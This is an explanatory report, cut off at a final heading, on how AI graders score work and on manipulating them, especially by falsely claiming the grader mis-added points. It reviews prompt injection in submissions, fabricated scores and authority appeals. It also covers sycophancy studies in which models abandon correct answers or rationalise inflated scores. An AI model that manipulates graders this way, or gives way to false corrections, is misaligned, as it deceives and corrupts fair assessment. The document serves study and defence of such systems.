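# Telling an AI grader its arithmetic was wrong: how false corrections change scores and why models accept them

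## How an AI grader arrives at a score

An AI grader is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, instructed to score work against a rubric, which lists the criteria and the points available for each. People can sometimes get a higher score by falsely telling the grader that it added up the points wrong and should recalculate. No published controlled experiment appears to isolate the effect of this false correction. The closest evidence comes from research on users who dispute a model's answers and on students who plant instructions in their work. How far that evidence applies depends on how a grader produces its score.

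### Where AI graders are in use

AI graders are most familiar in schools and universities. Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important You should give me full credits!*, attribute their growing use there to convenience, since a teacher can give a language model its criteria in ordinary prose, whereas older automatic graders had to learn from large sets of answers that humans had already marked. In some systems, such as the one that *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) describes, the model proposes scores and feedback, and the instructor remains responsible for the grade.

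Reviewers have begun to use AI graders too, at least for grant applications. *SAGE* (2026) presents a system that scores proposals on each criterion and gives human reviewers the evidence behind each score, so they can reject a claim or change a score.

AI developers and researchers use language models to grade the work of other language models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), from the mathematics testing platform MathArena, includes a grader that scores machine-written proofs from 0 to 7. Some designers limit how much this kind of grading counts. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of 100 programming tasks, keeps the criteria judged by a language model under 10% of the total grade because of concerns about bias and reliability. In the released version, those criteria carry 0.85% of the weight.

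### One submission, from prompt to number

In *When LLMs Help*, Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026) printed the full prompt of a grader they tried out in an undergraduate computer science course at a US university. The prompt starts with the model's role, a grading assistant, and its task, evaluating a student's answer. It then sets the rules for using the rubric, which require the model to choose exactly one item in each category and add up the points for those items. After that, it specifies the output format, a single JSON object (JSON is a standard layout of named fields that software can read). The prompt ends with four slots, for the problem, the rubric, the instructor's solution and the student's answer. Software fills the slots, and the model receives the whole prompt as one long text.

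The sample problem in the same paper concerns trading cards. Each pack holds one random card, there are n different cards, and the student has to prove that collecting them all takes on the order of n log n packs on average. The rubric gives 8, 6.5, 5, 3, 1 or 0 points for solution quality and up to 2 for writing quality. Suppose a student hands in a clearly written proof that contains all the main ideas but justifies one step badly. The matching rubric items give criterion scores of 6.5 for the solution and 2 for the writing, for a total of 8.5 out of 10.

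The 6.5 is a judgement on which competent graders can differ. Someone who thought the gap more serious would have chosen the item worth 5. In the trial by Mahinpei and colleagues, graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants picked the same item for solution quality in about 87% of cases, while the model and the graduate assistants agreed in about 67%. Often the model had found a real mistake but deducted more for it than the humans did. The 8.5 is the sum of 6.5 and 2, so once those two scores are settled, only one total is correct and anyone can easily check it.

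Grading designs differ in what they require the model to write. The prompt for a mathematics grader in *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) requires a single number between 0.0 and 5.0 and forbids any explanation. Most of the others require some reasoning. The MathArena prompt in *Beyond Benchmarks* requires an assessment that lists the points earned at each checkpoint and shows how they add up to the final score. In *OASIS* (2026), a grading platform that also handles video and audio, the model first writes a free-form analysis, and a second stage turns it into separate fields for evidence, rationale and score. Its developers found that the free-form text contained more detailed reasoning than replies that had to fit the fields from the start. The German prompt in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) requires a value for each criterion, allows a short piece of evidence from the student's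 answer beside it, and forbids any other field, so the model isn't asked for a total.

### The total as predicted text

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and numbers. At every step it takes in the whole text so far and computes a probability for each token that could come next:

p(next token | grading prompt, submission, everything written since)

Software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again on the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token. Above zero, the same essay can receive different scores on different runs, which is why Li and colleagues graded every answer five times and averaged the scores. But *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found that repeated calls make a grader's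 score steadier but no more accurate.

The total comes out of this process like any other word. When the reply to the trading-card proof reaches the place for the grade, "8.5" follows because, after a text that contains 6.5, 2.0 and an instruction to add, it is by far the likeliest continuation. The model may have learned to add very dependably. Even so, no separate calculator produces the figure unless the developers supply one, for instance by having ordinary code add the criterion scores. The output format of Mahinpei and colleagues even puts the field for the grade ahead of the field that lists the chosen rubric items, so in the visible reply the sum precedes its parts. (Their model, OpenAI's o3-mini, works through a problem in a separate stretch of text before it replies, and it may do the adding there.)

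Early AI graders sometimes added up points incorrectly. *Skill-Mix* (2023), a test of how well models combine several skills in one short text, reproduces a reply in which Llama 2, an open model from Meta, awarded points on five criteria that added up to 4 but gave a grade of 3. Such errors were common enough that the researchers stopped using the model's totals. A user who tells a grader it added wrong is therefore describing a kind of error that graders have made, though current models are much better at arithmetic and a mistake in adding five small whole numbers would now be surprising.

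The model computes each token from all the preceding text, so the rubric, the submission, a remark about the student, or a score the model has just written can shift the next token. *LLM Judges as Raters* reports that when a model scores several dimensions of an essay in one call, the scores share a common impression, like the "halo" psychologists find in human raters. Scoring each dimension in a separate call cut the halo by half. The paper labels this finding exploratory, and it concerns essays that nobody was disputing, but it suggests that scores written into the same context influence one another.

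### Score extraction

Score extraction is the step in which software finds the score in the model's text so it can be entered in a gradebook. It can be as simple as a pattern search. *Large Language Model as an Assignment Evaluator* (Chiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a National Taiwan University course in which software looked for the words "Final score" and copied the number after them. If the model responds in JSON, the software reads the score field.

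*SaaSBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI agents on building business software, uses a careful version of this process. Its grader, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 at temperature zero, must return a score and a brief explanation. The software strips stray formatting from the reply, reads the score, and moves any score outside the permitted range to the nearest limit. If it cannot read the reply, it drops that item from the calculation instead of counting it as zero.

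These safeguards deal with malformed replies and impossible scores, but they don't catch a wrong score within the permitted range. If the grader of the trading-card proof wrote 9.5 when its criterion scores added up to 8.5, a range check with a maximum of 10 would accept it. The software would catch the error only if it recomputed the sum.

### One-shot graders and chat graders

A one-shot grader receives the work once and returns a result, with no further exchange. Li and colleagues treat this as the normal case for homework, online tests and examinations, where students submit once, cannot converse with the model, and get a score without the reasoning behind it. Anything a student wants to tell the grader must therefore be in the submission.

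A chat grader works within a conversation, so anyone with access to that conversation can reply to the score. In the simplest case, a student pastes an essay and a rubric into a chatbot, asks for a grade, and then disputes it. Teachers also grade with chatbots. *When AI Is Fooled* (2025) tested six popular ones, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, on 32 real exam answers from a university course. It compared opening a new session for each student with grading the whole class in a single session, where each student's answer is still in the context when the model grades the next one. Either way, only the teacher can reply to the model, and students can influence it only through the answers they submit.

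In the usual design, a chat grader does not remember how it reached its score. The software sends the earlier messages back to the model as text each time someone adds a new one. In *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW* (2026), a study of grading handwritten university homework, the researchers use a second prompt to ask the model to explain the points it took off. They have to supply the student's solution, the relevant part of the rubric and the model's scoring output from the previous round. A student's objection is added to the context in the same way. The model then predicts its next total from the rubric, the essay, its first answer and the objection. Nothing in this process protects the old total, so the new one may differ.

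### Instructions and material in one stream

A model trained only on large amounts of ordinary text continues whatever text it gets. Instruction tuning trains it further on examples that pair an instruction with a suitable response, after which it tends to do what a request asks. AI graders depend on this training, because without it a teacher could not write "choose one item per category" and expect the model to comply. But a student's essay can also contain sentences in the form of instructions. Li and colleagues attribute the weakness of AI graders to the fact that models may follow deceptive instructions inside the input, whatever the developer intended. In their prompt template, the student's answer comes after the question and before the reference answer and rubric.

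Most software can keep commands separate from data. A program that looks up a name in a database can send the name separately from the command, so the database never executes the name, even if it looks like a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C points out that language models have no equivalent. Internally, a model only predicts the next token. He doubts that anyone will ever fully solve this problem, because every remedy so far tries to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that lacks one.

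*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how tags label each part of the text as coming from the system's developer, the user, the model itself or an outside tool such as a web search. The model should give the developer's text more weight than the user's, and treat outside material as information rather than instructions. But the tags are themselves tokens in the same stream, and the model has to learn from training to respect them. When Ye and colleagues examined the internal states of several models, they found that a passage's wording and style often mattered more than its tag. The models represented text that sounded like a user's as coming from the user, even when it had a different tag.

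In prompt injection, an untrusted party exploits this by supplying text that the model treats as an instruction. The injection is direct when the person types the text to the model and indirect when the text is in material that the model processes. In David C's example, a recruiter has a model score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV asking for approval. The line doesn't need to be visible to a human reader as long as the model receives it, according to *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security.

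Sycophancy is a separate weakness that requires no disguised command. It is a model's tendency to fit its answers to what the user believes or wants, at the expense of accuracy. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the known problems of language models that act as judges. A sycophantic chat grader might raise a score because the student seems sure that it is too low. A student who falsely says the points were added wrongly can exploit both weaknesses, because the student is making a factual claim and also asking for a new calculation. In a chat, this looks like feedback that a helpful assistant should take seriously, but inside an essay there is no first score to correct, because the model reads the claim before grading begins.

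## The false arithmetic claim, step by step

Brinnae Bent, who teaches artificial intelligence and cybersecurity at Duke University, gives her students an assignment called Hack Your Grade. Each student tries to talk a chatbot into giving them the grade they want, although it is instructed not to award an A. The chatbot runs on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and the final grade it gives is the student's real grade for the assignment. Bent told OpenAI's education newsletter that a student who asks for an A may get a 75, and may get a 78 after asking again.

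Some students kept pushing or used social engineering, the kind of manipulation con artists use to win people's trust. Others told the chatbot about their effort or accomplishments. The more technical ones asked it to take on a different role, or to process a grade expression that added up to a higher score. That expression is the most similar documented example to the false arithmetic claim in a grading setting, because it uses a sum to raise the grade. But Bent doesn't give its wording or say how often it worked. Duke University's *Pushing Boundaries* (2025), which describes the exercise as a game against a model designed to resist awarding high grades, gives no success rates either.

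Other documented cases involve a wrong sum or a disputed grade, but not both. At the Def Con hacker conference in Las Vegas in 2023, a student, Kennedy Mays, got a model to state that 9 plus 10 equals 21. According to the Irish Examiner's *9+10=21*, the model first agreed to say so as an inside joke with Mays, and several prompts later it gave the wrong sum without qualification. Mays was taking part in a contest to find flaws in eight models. ITPro Today reports that the judges accepted 76% of the submitted attempts to produce faulty maths, a higher share than in any other category. That figure covers only submitted attempts, presumably the ones contestants thought had worked. The organisers' summary, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), counts more than 17,000 conversations but only 2,702 submissions. The figure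 also applies only to models from 2023.

The best record of disputed grades comes from a programming course at Gebze Technical University in Turkey. *Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education* (Aytutuldu, Yol and Akgul, 2025) describes how students there could appeal scores from an AI grader. A language model then reviewed each grade using the question, the rubric, the student's work, the first evaluation and the student's objection. It changed 137 of 185 grades, and the average for all the appealed work rose from 21.6 to 34.4 on a 100-point scale. But the study does not separate justified appeals from unjustified ones, so the increase may largely reflect poor grading the first time. The complaints it mentions are about matters such as zero credit for partly correct answers, and none is about addition, so the success rate of the recalculation trick remains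 unmeasured.

### From 6 to 8

Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *This is an Excellent Paper*, had several models grade papers on five criteria, each worth 0, 1 or 2 points: clarity of purpose, structure, use of evidence, depth of analysis and writing quality. Suppose a chat grader applies this rubric to an essay and awards 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1, for a total of 6 out of 10. The student replies that the points add up to 8 and asks for the corrected total. The student has not changed the essay or offered a new argument about its quality.

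The table shows four ways in which the model could respond.

| Response | Criterion scores after the dispute | Total | Would adding the scores again reveal a problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds again and keeps its total | 1, 1, 2, 1, 1 | 6 | No, the total is correct |
| Changes only the total | 1, 1, 2, 1, 1 | 8 | Yes |
| Raises criterion scores to fit | for example 1, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 8 | No |
| Adds false scores that the student supplied | for example 2, 1, 2, 1, 2 | 8 | No |

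A model that re-adds the five scores from its first reply will answer 6. An auditor who reads the conversation later will see that the total was disputed but did not change.

If the model gives a total of 8 but leaves the criterion scores alone, its new reply contradicts itself, and anyone who adds the five scores can see it. Chang (2026), in *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control*, documents a similar contradiction in mathematical word problems. He added a wrong answer to each problem and stated that the user had calculated it. Some models worked out the right value, recognised that the user's figure was wrong, and still gave the user's figure as their answer. In his illustration, the working leads to 360 but the final answer is 396. Chang's models received the suggested number with the question, so they were not taking back an earlier answer, as a grader in a dispute would be. His way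 of detecting the contradiction also works for grading, though. A second model checks only whether the answer follows from the working, so it doesn't need to know the right answer. Likewise, an auditor can reject a total of 8 for scores of 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1 without having read the essay.

An auditor can check the grader's arithmetic only if the grader has to write down its criterion scores. The prompt in *Can You Trick the Grader?* allows only a single number, so an auditor would see the score change from 6 to 8 but have no criterion scores to add up.

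A model can also change the individual scores to fit the new total. The essay already has full points for its use of evidence, so the model has to raise any two of the other four scores from 1 to 2. If it raises structure and depth of analysis, the sum is 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 8, and checking the arithmetic won't reveal a problem. The model may also write a new comment to justify each increase. Chang argues that such rationalisation takes skill. On a set of 100 long problems, the older GPT-3.5 never adopted the user's wrong answer, while the more capable models did so in 8% of cases. On easier problems, where a justification is easier to invent, GPT-3.5 often adopted the wrong answer. Eight cases are weak evidence for a general rule, but they are a reason not to assume that a better model's errors will be easier to spot.

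Rereading the essay may not reveal that the scores were raised, either. Competent graders often differ by a point on a criterion, so a second grader might honestly give this essay an 8. The history of the scores is better evidence. The student disputed only the addition, which gave the model no reason to change the scores for structure or depth of analysis. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* requires each score to be traceable to explicit criteria in the rubric. A point that the model added to make the scores match a total fails this requirement, even if the new comment borrows the rubric's wording. To notice the added point, an auditor needs the scores from before the dispute.

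The student can also falsify the numbers and leave the adding to the model. They might list the five scores as 2, 1, 2, 1 and 2, as though the grader had awarded them, and ask for the total. The model adds them correctly and answers 8. The grade expression in Hack Your Grade may have worked like this. *Frontier Language Models are not Robust to Adversarial Arithmetic* (2023) tried a related approach on plain sums. One of its prompts gives a spurious argument for a wrong result and leaves only the final value for the model to fill in. In a grading dispute, an auditor can find the false numbers by comparing them with the grader's first reply. If the system has kept only the latest reply, the entry looks the same as one for an essay that earned an 8.

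### Which score the software records

A score of 8 in a chat window has no effect on a student's grade until it reaches a gradebook, so a student who pastes an essay into a chatbot for practice gains no credit by persuading it to raise the score. In Hack Your Grade, the chatbot's final grade counts by design, so each new score replaces the one before. In other setups, the result depends on how the score is extracted.

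The grader in *LLM-based Automated Grading with Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) produces reasoning along with its judgement, and software uses a pattern search to find the final grade in the raw output. This is simple with a single reply, but after a dispute the conversation contains two totals, and the search pattern determines which one is recorded. The software records 6 if it takes the first match and 8 if it takes the last number in the conversation. Taking the last number is a natural choice when the grader reasons first and gives its verdict at the end. Nobody seems to have counted how many grading tools take the last number.

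Taking the last number in the conversation as the grade can record a wrong grade even when the model correctly refuses the false correction. If the model replies that the total is 6 and not 8, the recorded grade is 8.

Searching for a label avoids this accident, but it also lets students know which words the grader needs to print. In the National Taiwan University course where software looked for "Final score", some students planted text in their assignments to make the grader print those words followed by the maximum score. Chiang and colleagues ran one such attempt 20 times and got 10 out of 10 every time. On the assignment with the most attempts, 44% of students tried to manipulate the grader. They used hidden instructions rather than disputing a score, but both methods rely on software that accepts whatever number appears in the expected place.

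The software can also add up the scores. *Rubric Is All You Need* (2025) describes a system for grading programming assignments in which ordinary code computes the final mark, because the designers consider language models unreliable at arithmetic. If the essay grader worked this way and the model changed only its total, the code would still record 6. But the code would also add up any criterion scores the model had raised, or any false numbers it had copied from the student into its score fields.

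### What each part of the claim contributes

The student tells the grader that it made an error, gives a total, and asks for a new result. Some students would also appeal to authority, for example by saying that a teaching assistant has already checked the sum. No study appears to have removed these parts one at a time in a grading dispute, so the evidence for each part's effect comes from other settings.

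Claiming an error puts the 6 in doubt, and the claim is believable because AI graders do make adding errors. *CoTAL* (2025), a study of how to improve AI grading of classroom assessments, compared its method with a simpler AI grader. In 7 of 32 test cases, the simpler grader added its scores incorrectly and reported a total one point too low. In one of these cases, it awarded 8 points but reported a total of 7. The improved method still made this mistake twice.

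Researchers also use the same kind of statement to prompt models to correct real errors. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), a detector examines a small model's internal activity for signs of an error in a calculation step. When it flags a step, the researchers tell the model that the step is incorrect, in wording that ranges from mild to emphatic, to see whether it can fix the mistake. A false correction can have exactly the same wording, so the model can tell the two apart only by checking the numbers. The statement also doesn't specify whether the total should be higher or lower. A model told only that it added wrongly might check and get 6 again, and if it does change the total, it might lower it.

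The supplied total indicates both the direction and the size of the change. In an example from *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), a user who believes that 18 − 12 = 5 asks what the model believes, and the model answers 5. The paper classes this as sycophantic agreement and treats it separately from flattery, so a model may adopt a user's wrong number without otherwise being ingratiating. If the user supplies an 8, that number also becomes part of the text from which the model predicts its next total.

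A slightly inflated total probably helps the student more than a wildly inflated one. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) tested whether models go along with users who endorse wrong sums. Those sums were wrong by a factor of at least 100,000 so that the models could clearly recognise them as false. An 8 is much less obviously wrong because it is within the rubric's range and only two points above the true total, so a grader that rejects absurd sums might still accept it.

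The request for a new result produces a second score to record. Without it, the model could apologise and concede that the student may be right, and the 6 would remain the only total in the conversation. The wording of the request probably matters too. The model can answer a request for the corrected total with one number, but if the student asks it to recalculate criterion by criterion, it is more likely to write out 1 + 1 + 2 + 1 + 1 first. After writing that, it is most likely to give 6 as the total, so insisting on a full recalculation may defeat the student's own claim.

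A claim to authority gives the model a reason to accept the 8 without checking the sum. Fortune (2025) reports on University of Pennsylvania experiments with GPT-4o mini, the model behind Hack Your Grade. Across 28,000 conversations, the researchers tried seven persuasion principles, including authority, and made the model far more likely to insult them or explain how to synthesise lidocaine, a regulated drug. Unlike a request to correct a sum, those requests asked the model to break its own rules. The Def Con contest also covered factual questions, and its organisers found that users who acted authoritatively on a topic could get a model to agree with them even when they were wrong.

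The grading study by Wanjura and colleagues also has some evidence on this point. They hid instructions in papers, either as a single sentence or as a long paragraph that claimed absolute authority over all earlier instructions. With GPT-4o mini, the long version had up to six times the effect of the short one. Since it was also longer and more specific, it is unclear how much of the difference came from the claim to authority.

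### Pleas, orders and corrections

A student who wants more than a 6 could also ask for a better grade, or order the model to ignore its rubric. In *Hacking LLMs*, Anand reports that he found both in a data science course where GPT-4o mini evaluated the students' programs. Fewer than 20 students tried to sway the model openly. Some left comments in their code ordering the model to mark every criterion as met. One asked for very easy marking and assured the model that they had checked the code and it deserved full marks. Anand's safeguard caught that attempt and graded the work again, but the score stayed high, and he couldn't tell whether the code was good or the argument had worked.

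The plea appeals to effort or need, and the rubric awards no points for either. The order conflicts with the developer's instructions and is recognisable as an order. Researchers have tested orders on AI graders many times, and the results depend heavily on the model and its prompt. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) added one line to essays that told the grader to disregard its instructions and award the maximum. With a simple, unprotected grading prompt, scores rose by an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale, and every essay gained at least 2. Wanjura and colleagues found that hidden orders raised the scores given by the leading models they tested by only about 2.6 percentage points on average, compared with nearly 20 for GPT-4o mini.

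A false correction is plausibly harder to resist because the student isn't asking for a favour or breaking a stated rule. A grader is supposed to report an accurate total, so it ought to change a wrong one, and a student who points out a real mistake is helping. Developers can train a model to refuse special treatment and to ignore orders from students, but the only thing wrong with this message is its false claim about the numbers.

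Schools treat such requests as legitimate too. A CT Mirror (2026) article about a Connecticut school district describes an AI grading tool with a built-in dispute button. A teacher who wrote for EdSurge about building an AI grading tool has given points back several times, usually because a screenshot had cut off part of the student's work or the writing was too faint for the tool to read. The teacher also noticed that students challenge the tool much more readily than they challenge a person. An AI grader that dismissed every complaint would be unfair to students whose work it couldn't fully read.

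One objection is that a model can check the claim, because 1 + 1 + 2 + 1 + 1 has only one answer. A model that does the sum has a conclusive reason to refuse. A plea to reconsider the depth of analysis could work better on such a model, because how generously to grade is a matter of opinion. A false correction can also break the grader's rules. Bent's chatbot is not allowed to give an A, so accepting a "corrected" total that amounts to an A would violate its instructions.

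No published experiment appears to compare pleas, orders and false corrections directly. A fair comparison would give the same grader the same essays and send it one of the three after the first score. It would also need true corrections, because a grader that ignored all objections would get a perfect result on the false ones. Existing results for orders can't replace this comparison, since they come mostly from text inside submissions rather than disputes over a score.

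The nearest evidence comes from scientific peer review. In *When AI reviews science*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two AI referees on papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, and found that they yielded to confident rebuttals that contained no evidence. Like a false correction, such a rebuttal tells the referee it was wrong and doesn't ask for a favour. Human reviewers at the same conference left 75–81% of their scores unchanged after authors replied in 2024 and 2025, according to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), though those replies ranged from weak to well supported. But a good argument might properly change a referee's judgement of a paper, whereas it can't change the total of five criterion scores. A model that yields on a paper's quality may still reject a false correction to a sum that it can check in one line.

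## How often models give way when told they are wrong

Researchers call a user's challenge to a model's answer "pushback", and a false correction is one kind. Most pushback experiments use questions with a known right answer, so researchers can tell whether a model gave up a correct answer or a mistaken one. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) reports the experiment that most resembles a dispute over a grader's total.

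### The same answer, put to the model in different ways

Kim and Khashabi took 300 questions from each of five multiple-choice datasets, which cover common sense, logic, medicine and many academic subjects. Eight models reasoned through each question and chose an option. Four were from OpenAI (GPT-4.1, its mini and nano versions, and GPT-4o mini), three were from Meta's Llama family, and one was DeepSeek V3. When two models disagreed, the researchers could challenge one with the other's answer. They selected disagreements so that the challenged model had been right about half the time, although the share was only 40% for GPT-4.1 nano. When the challenged model had been wrong, the challenge always offered the right answer.

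They then measured how often the model switched to the challenger's answer. They calculated this persuasion rate over all cases, over the cases in which the first answer was right, and over the cases in which it was wrong:

F = P(final answer = challenger's answer)

F_c = P(final answer = challenger's answer, given a right first answer)

F_i = P(final answer = challenger's answer, given a wrong first answer)

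F_c measures how much damage a mistaken user can do, and F_i measures how readily the model accepts a justified correction. The correction rate is F_i − F_c, in percentage points. A model that changed its answer whenever anyone objected would have a correction rate of zero, and so would a model that never changed it.

The researchers presented the challenger's answer in seven ways. The table gives averages for the eight models.

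| How the model received the other answer | Overall (F) | Right answers displaced (F_c) | Wrong answers replaced (F_i) | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion that the answer should be X | 84.5% | 75.7% | 92.9% | 17.1 |
| Full reasoning, offered for assessment | 56.1% | 45.2% | 66.4% | 21.1 |
| "Are you sure?" with the other answer | 53.8% | 42.5% | 64.5% | 22.0 |
| Short remark on where the reasoning diverges | 48.6% | 38.1% | 58.8% | 20.8 |
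| Both answers side by side, with the model as judge | 43.6% | 31.1% | 55.7% | 24.6 |
| Part of the reasoning, offered for assessment | 43.3% | 34.3% | 51.9% | 17.6 |
| Answer alone, offered for assessment | 24.1% | 16.4% | 31.7% | 15.2 |

If the average model gave 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones, and was told without any supporting argument that each was wrong, it would lose about 38 of the right answers and fix about 46 of the wrong ones. It would end up with eight or nine more right answers than it started with, but only because half of its first answers were wrong.

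When simply told they were wrong, even the best model, GPT-4.1, gave up 46.6% of its correct answers, and Llama 3.3 70B gave up 97.5%. GPT-4o mini, the model used in Duke's Hack Your Grade exercise, gave up 61.2%. But when the researchers formally asked it to assess the same answers, it gave up only 2.8% of its correct ones.

Kim and Khashabi attribute such differences to style, and conclude that casual confidence can persuade a model more than a detailed argument. But the formal message also asks the model to assess the answer, consider its own earlier analysis and reply in a fixed format, none of which the bare assertion does. The request to assess may therefore have helped the models resist as much as the formal tone did.

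In the side-by-side comparison, the model received the question with its own answer and the challenger's, and had to analyse both lines of reasoning before choosing. Seven of the eight models adopted the challenger's answer less often here than when a user sent them the same full reasoning as a reply, though for DeepSeek V3 the difference was too small to rule out chance. GPT-4o mini adopted it more often, in 46.1% of comparisons versus 37.6% of conversations. On average, the comparison had the best correction rate of the seven methods, so the models were better at telling good challenges from bad ones when no user was arguing with them.

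The quality of the argument made some difference. Kim and Khashabi had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, score both sides' reasoning on a 25-point scale in 319 of the full-reasoning cases. On average, the challenger's reasoning scored 0.89 points higher when the challenged model changed its answer, and the challenged model's own reasoning scored 2.58 points higher when it kept its answer.

### From a multiple-choice answer to a disputed total

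Of these messages, the bare assertion is the most similar to a false correction. After the model answers, the user names a different answer as the right one without giving a reason, just as a student might tell a grader that the total should be 8. The wrong answers in the experiment were also believable, like a slightly inflated total, because another model had chosen each of them.

The questions were harder than simple addition, though. Kim and Khashabi left out several datasets because most models answered more than 95% of the questions correctly, which produced too few disagreements to study. Adding 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1 is more like those easy questions than the ones they kept. All eight models were also less likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one, whatever the form of the challenge, so they seem to resist more when they have good grounds for their answer. If so, a grader that has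 just written out the addition should give way less often than the models did on these questions.

Across the six kinds of user challenge, the models gave up more of their right answers on common-sense questions (56.8%) than on MMLU, a broad collection of academic questions (31.4%), possibly because common-sense questions leave more room for argument. If so, a student should find it easier to dispute a grader's judgement about depth of analysis than its arithmetic.

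The experiment differs from grading in other ways. The challenger's answer was already among the options in a multiple-choice question, whereas a supplied total comes only from the student. The models had no rubric to apply and no developer's instruction to protect a score, and nothing depended on their answers. They are also older models, with the GPT-4.1 versions dating from April 2025. Because of these differences, the 75.7% does not estimate how often the recalculation trick works, but it does show that an unsupported assertion can make a model abandon an answer it reached by reasoning.

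In the conversation logs, Kim and Khashabi found that the models seldom apologised and instead distorted or dropped their earlier reasoning to match the user's answer. A grader that accepted a false correction could likewise raise its criterion scores until they added up to 8.

### "Are you sure?"

Two years earlier, *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) had shown that a user could make models change their answers without naming an alternative. In its FlipFlop experiment, a model completed a classification task, such as deciding whether an argument was valid or whether a summary matched its source. The user then questioned the answer with one of five short messages. If the model's reply didn't make its final choice clear, the user asked for it once more.

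Laban and colleagues ran 67,640 of these conversations with ten models and seven tasks. The models changed their answers 46% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 17 percentage points on average. GPT-4, the most accurate at the start, changed 10.4% of its right answers and lost 6.4 points of accuracy, while Claude 1.3 changed 59.9% and lost 35.1 points. Models of that time often apologised, and Llama 2 7B did so in 92.7% of its conversations.

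The user's wording had a large effect. When asked whether it was absolutely certain, the model abandoned 21.4% of its right answers, compared with 54.4% when the user said "I don't think so, are you sure?" The figure was similar, at 52.2%, when the user claimed that a teacher had called the answer wrong.

Laban and colleagues count authoritative personas as a successful strategy because both of theirs were among the three most effective messages. But in their closest comparison, "I don't think so" made models abandon fewer right answers when the user claimed a doctorate in linguistics (43.9%) than when the message was sent on its own. A student may therefore gain little by adding that a teaching assistant has already checked the sum.

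### Objections before and after the answer

SycEval, a 2025 benchmark, tested ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on mathematics problems and medical questions. The models changed their answers to suit the user in 58.19% of cases. Most of these changes were improvements. The model moved to a right answer in 43.52% of cases and to a wrong one in 14.66%. Only the moves to a wrong answer resemble a grader accepting a false correction. These percentages are shares of all cases, so they aren't comparable with Kim and Khashabi's 75.7%, which covers only cases that began with a right answer.

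*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), a study of how sycophancy develops in training, describes the procedure in detail and reuses it with a different set of mathematics problems. After the model's first answer, another language model writes material for an objection to that answer. The objection comes in four strengths and two positions, for a total of eight versions per question. It either follows the model's answer in the same conversation (in-context) or opens a new conversation, before the question (preemptive).

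In SycEval, models gave way in 61.75% of cases when the objection came before their answer and 56.52% when it came after. The difference was especially marked on computational tasks, but it was not significant on the medical questions. Taken at face value, the mathematics result suggests that a false claim is slightly more likely to sway a grader before it has produced a score than after.

Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found a flaw in the benchmark's comparison of in-context and preemptive objections. The two weaker kinds of in-context objection state only that the model is wrong. The preemptive versions of these come before the model has answered, so they have to suggest a specific alternative answer. The benchmark therefore couldn't separate the effect of an objection's timing from the effect of suggesting an answer.

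Gupta and colleagues added the missing condition, an objection that comes after the model's answer and names a different one. They tested three small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions and on SycEval's own mathematics and medical items. With the timing held constant, the models were 14.1 to 48.9 points more likely to adopt an answer when the objection named it. When objections made before and after the model's answer both named an answer, three of the five comparisons reversed SycEval's result. On multiple-choice questions, for example, Llama 3.1 8B adopted the user's answer 33.1 points less often when the objection came first. Qwen3 4B did not show this reversal.

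This is the best evidence so far on how much supplying a total adds to the effect of a false correction. Part of the measured effect may come from redirecting changes the model would have made anyway, because a model that abandons its answer could otherwise pick any of the remaining options. That redirection is useful to a student who wants an 8. Small open models are easier to sway than the large ones many graders use, so the effect may not be the same size in those graders.

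Gupta and colleagues also found that the position of a formatting instruction affects how often models give way. Some tests include an instruction to reply with only the letter of the answer, so that software can read it. When the researchers moved this instruction from the objection to the original question, Qwen2.5 3B gave way 19.0 points more often and Qwen3 4B gave way 7.8 points less often on the same 36 questions. AI graders usually receive formatting instructions in the original prompt, so an experiment that puts them in the objection may overstate or understate how easily a student could sway a grader.

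The wording of the objection and the scoring method affect the results just as much. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that one version of an objection made small models abandon their answers in 0.9% of cases, while three paraphrases that left out the request to reconsider did so in 25–30%. In at least half of the cases counted as abandonment, the model had not abandoned its answer. For example, a model told that its friends disagreed might reply that it had no friends, and the scoring counted this as giving way.

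The model that scores the replies can also be wrong. *FIGS* (2026) repeated SycEval's procedure on 400 samples using its strongest objections. GPT-4o scored 93 samples as sycophantic, while Gemini 3.8 Flash scored only 40 that way from the same replies. In some cases the tested model had kept its correct position, but GPT-4o marked the reply wrong because its wording or format differed from the reference answer. A single rate from one of these experiments is therefore less informative than a comparison between conditions within it.

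### Wrong sums and disputed verdicts

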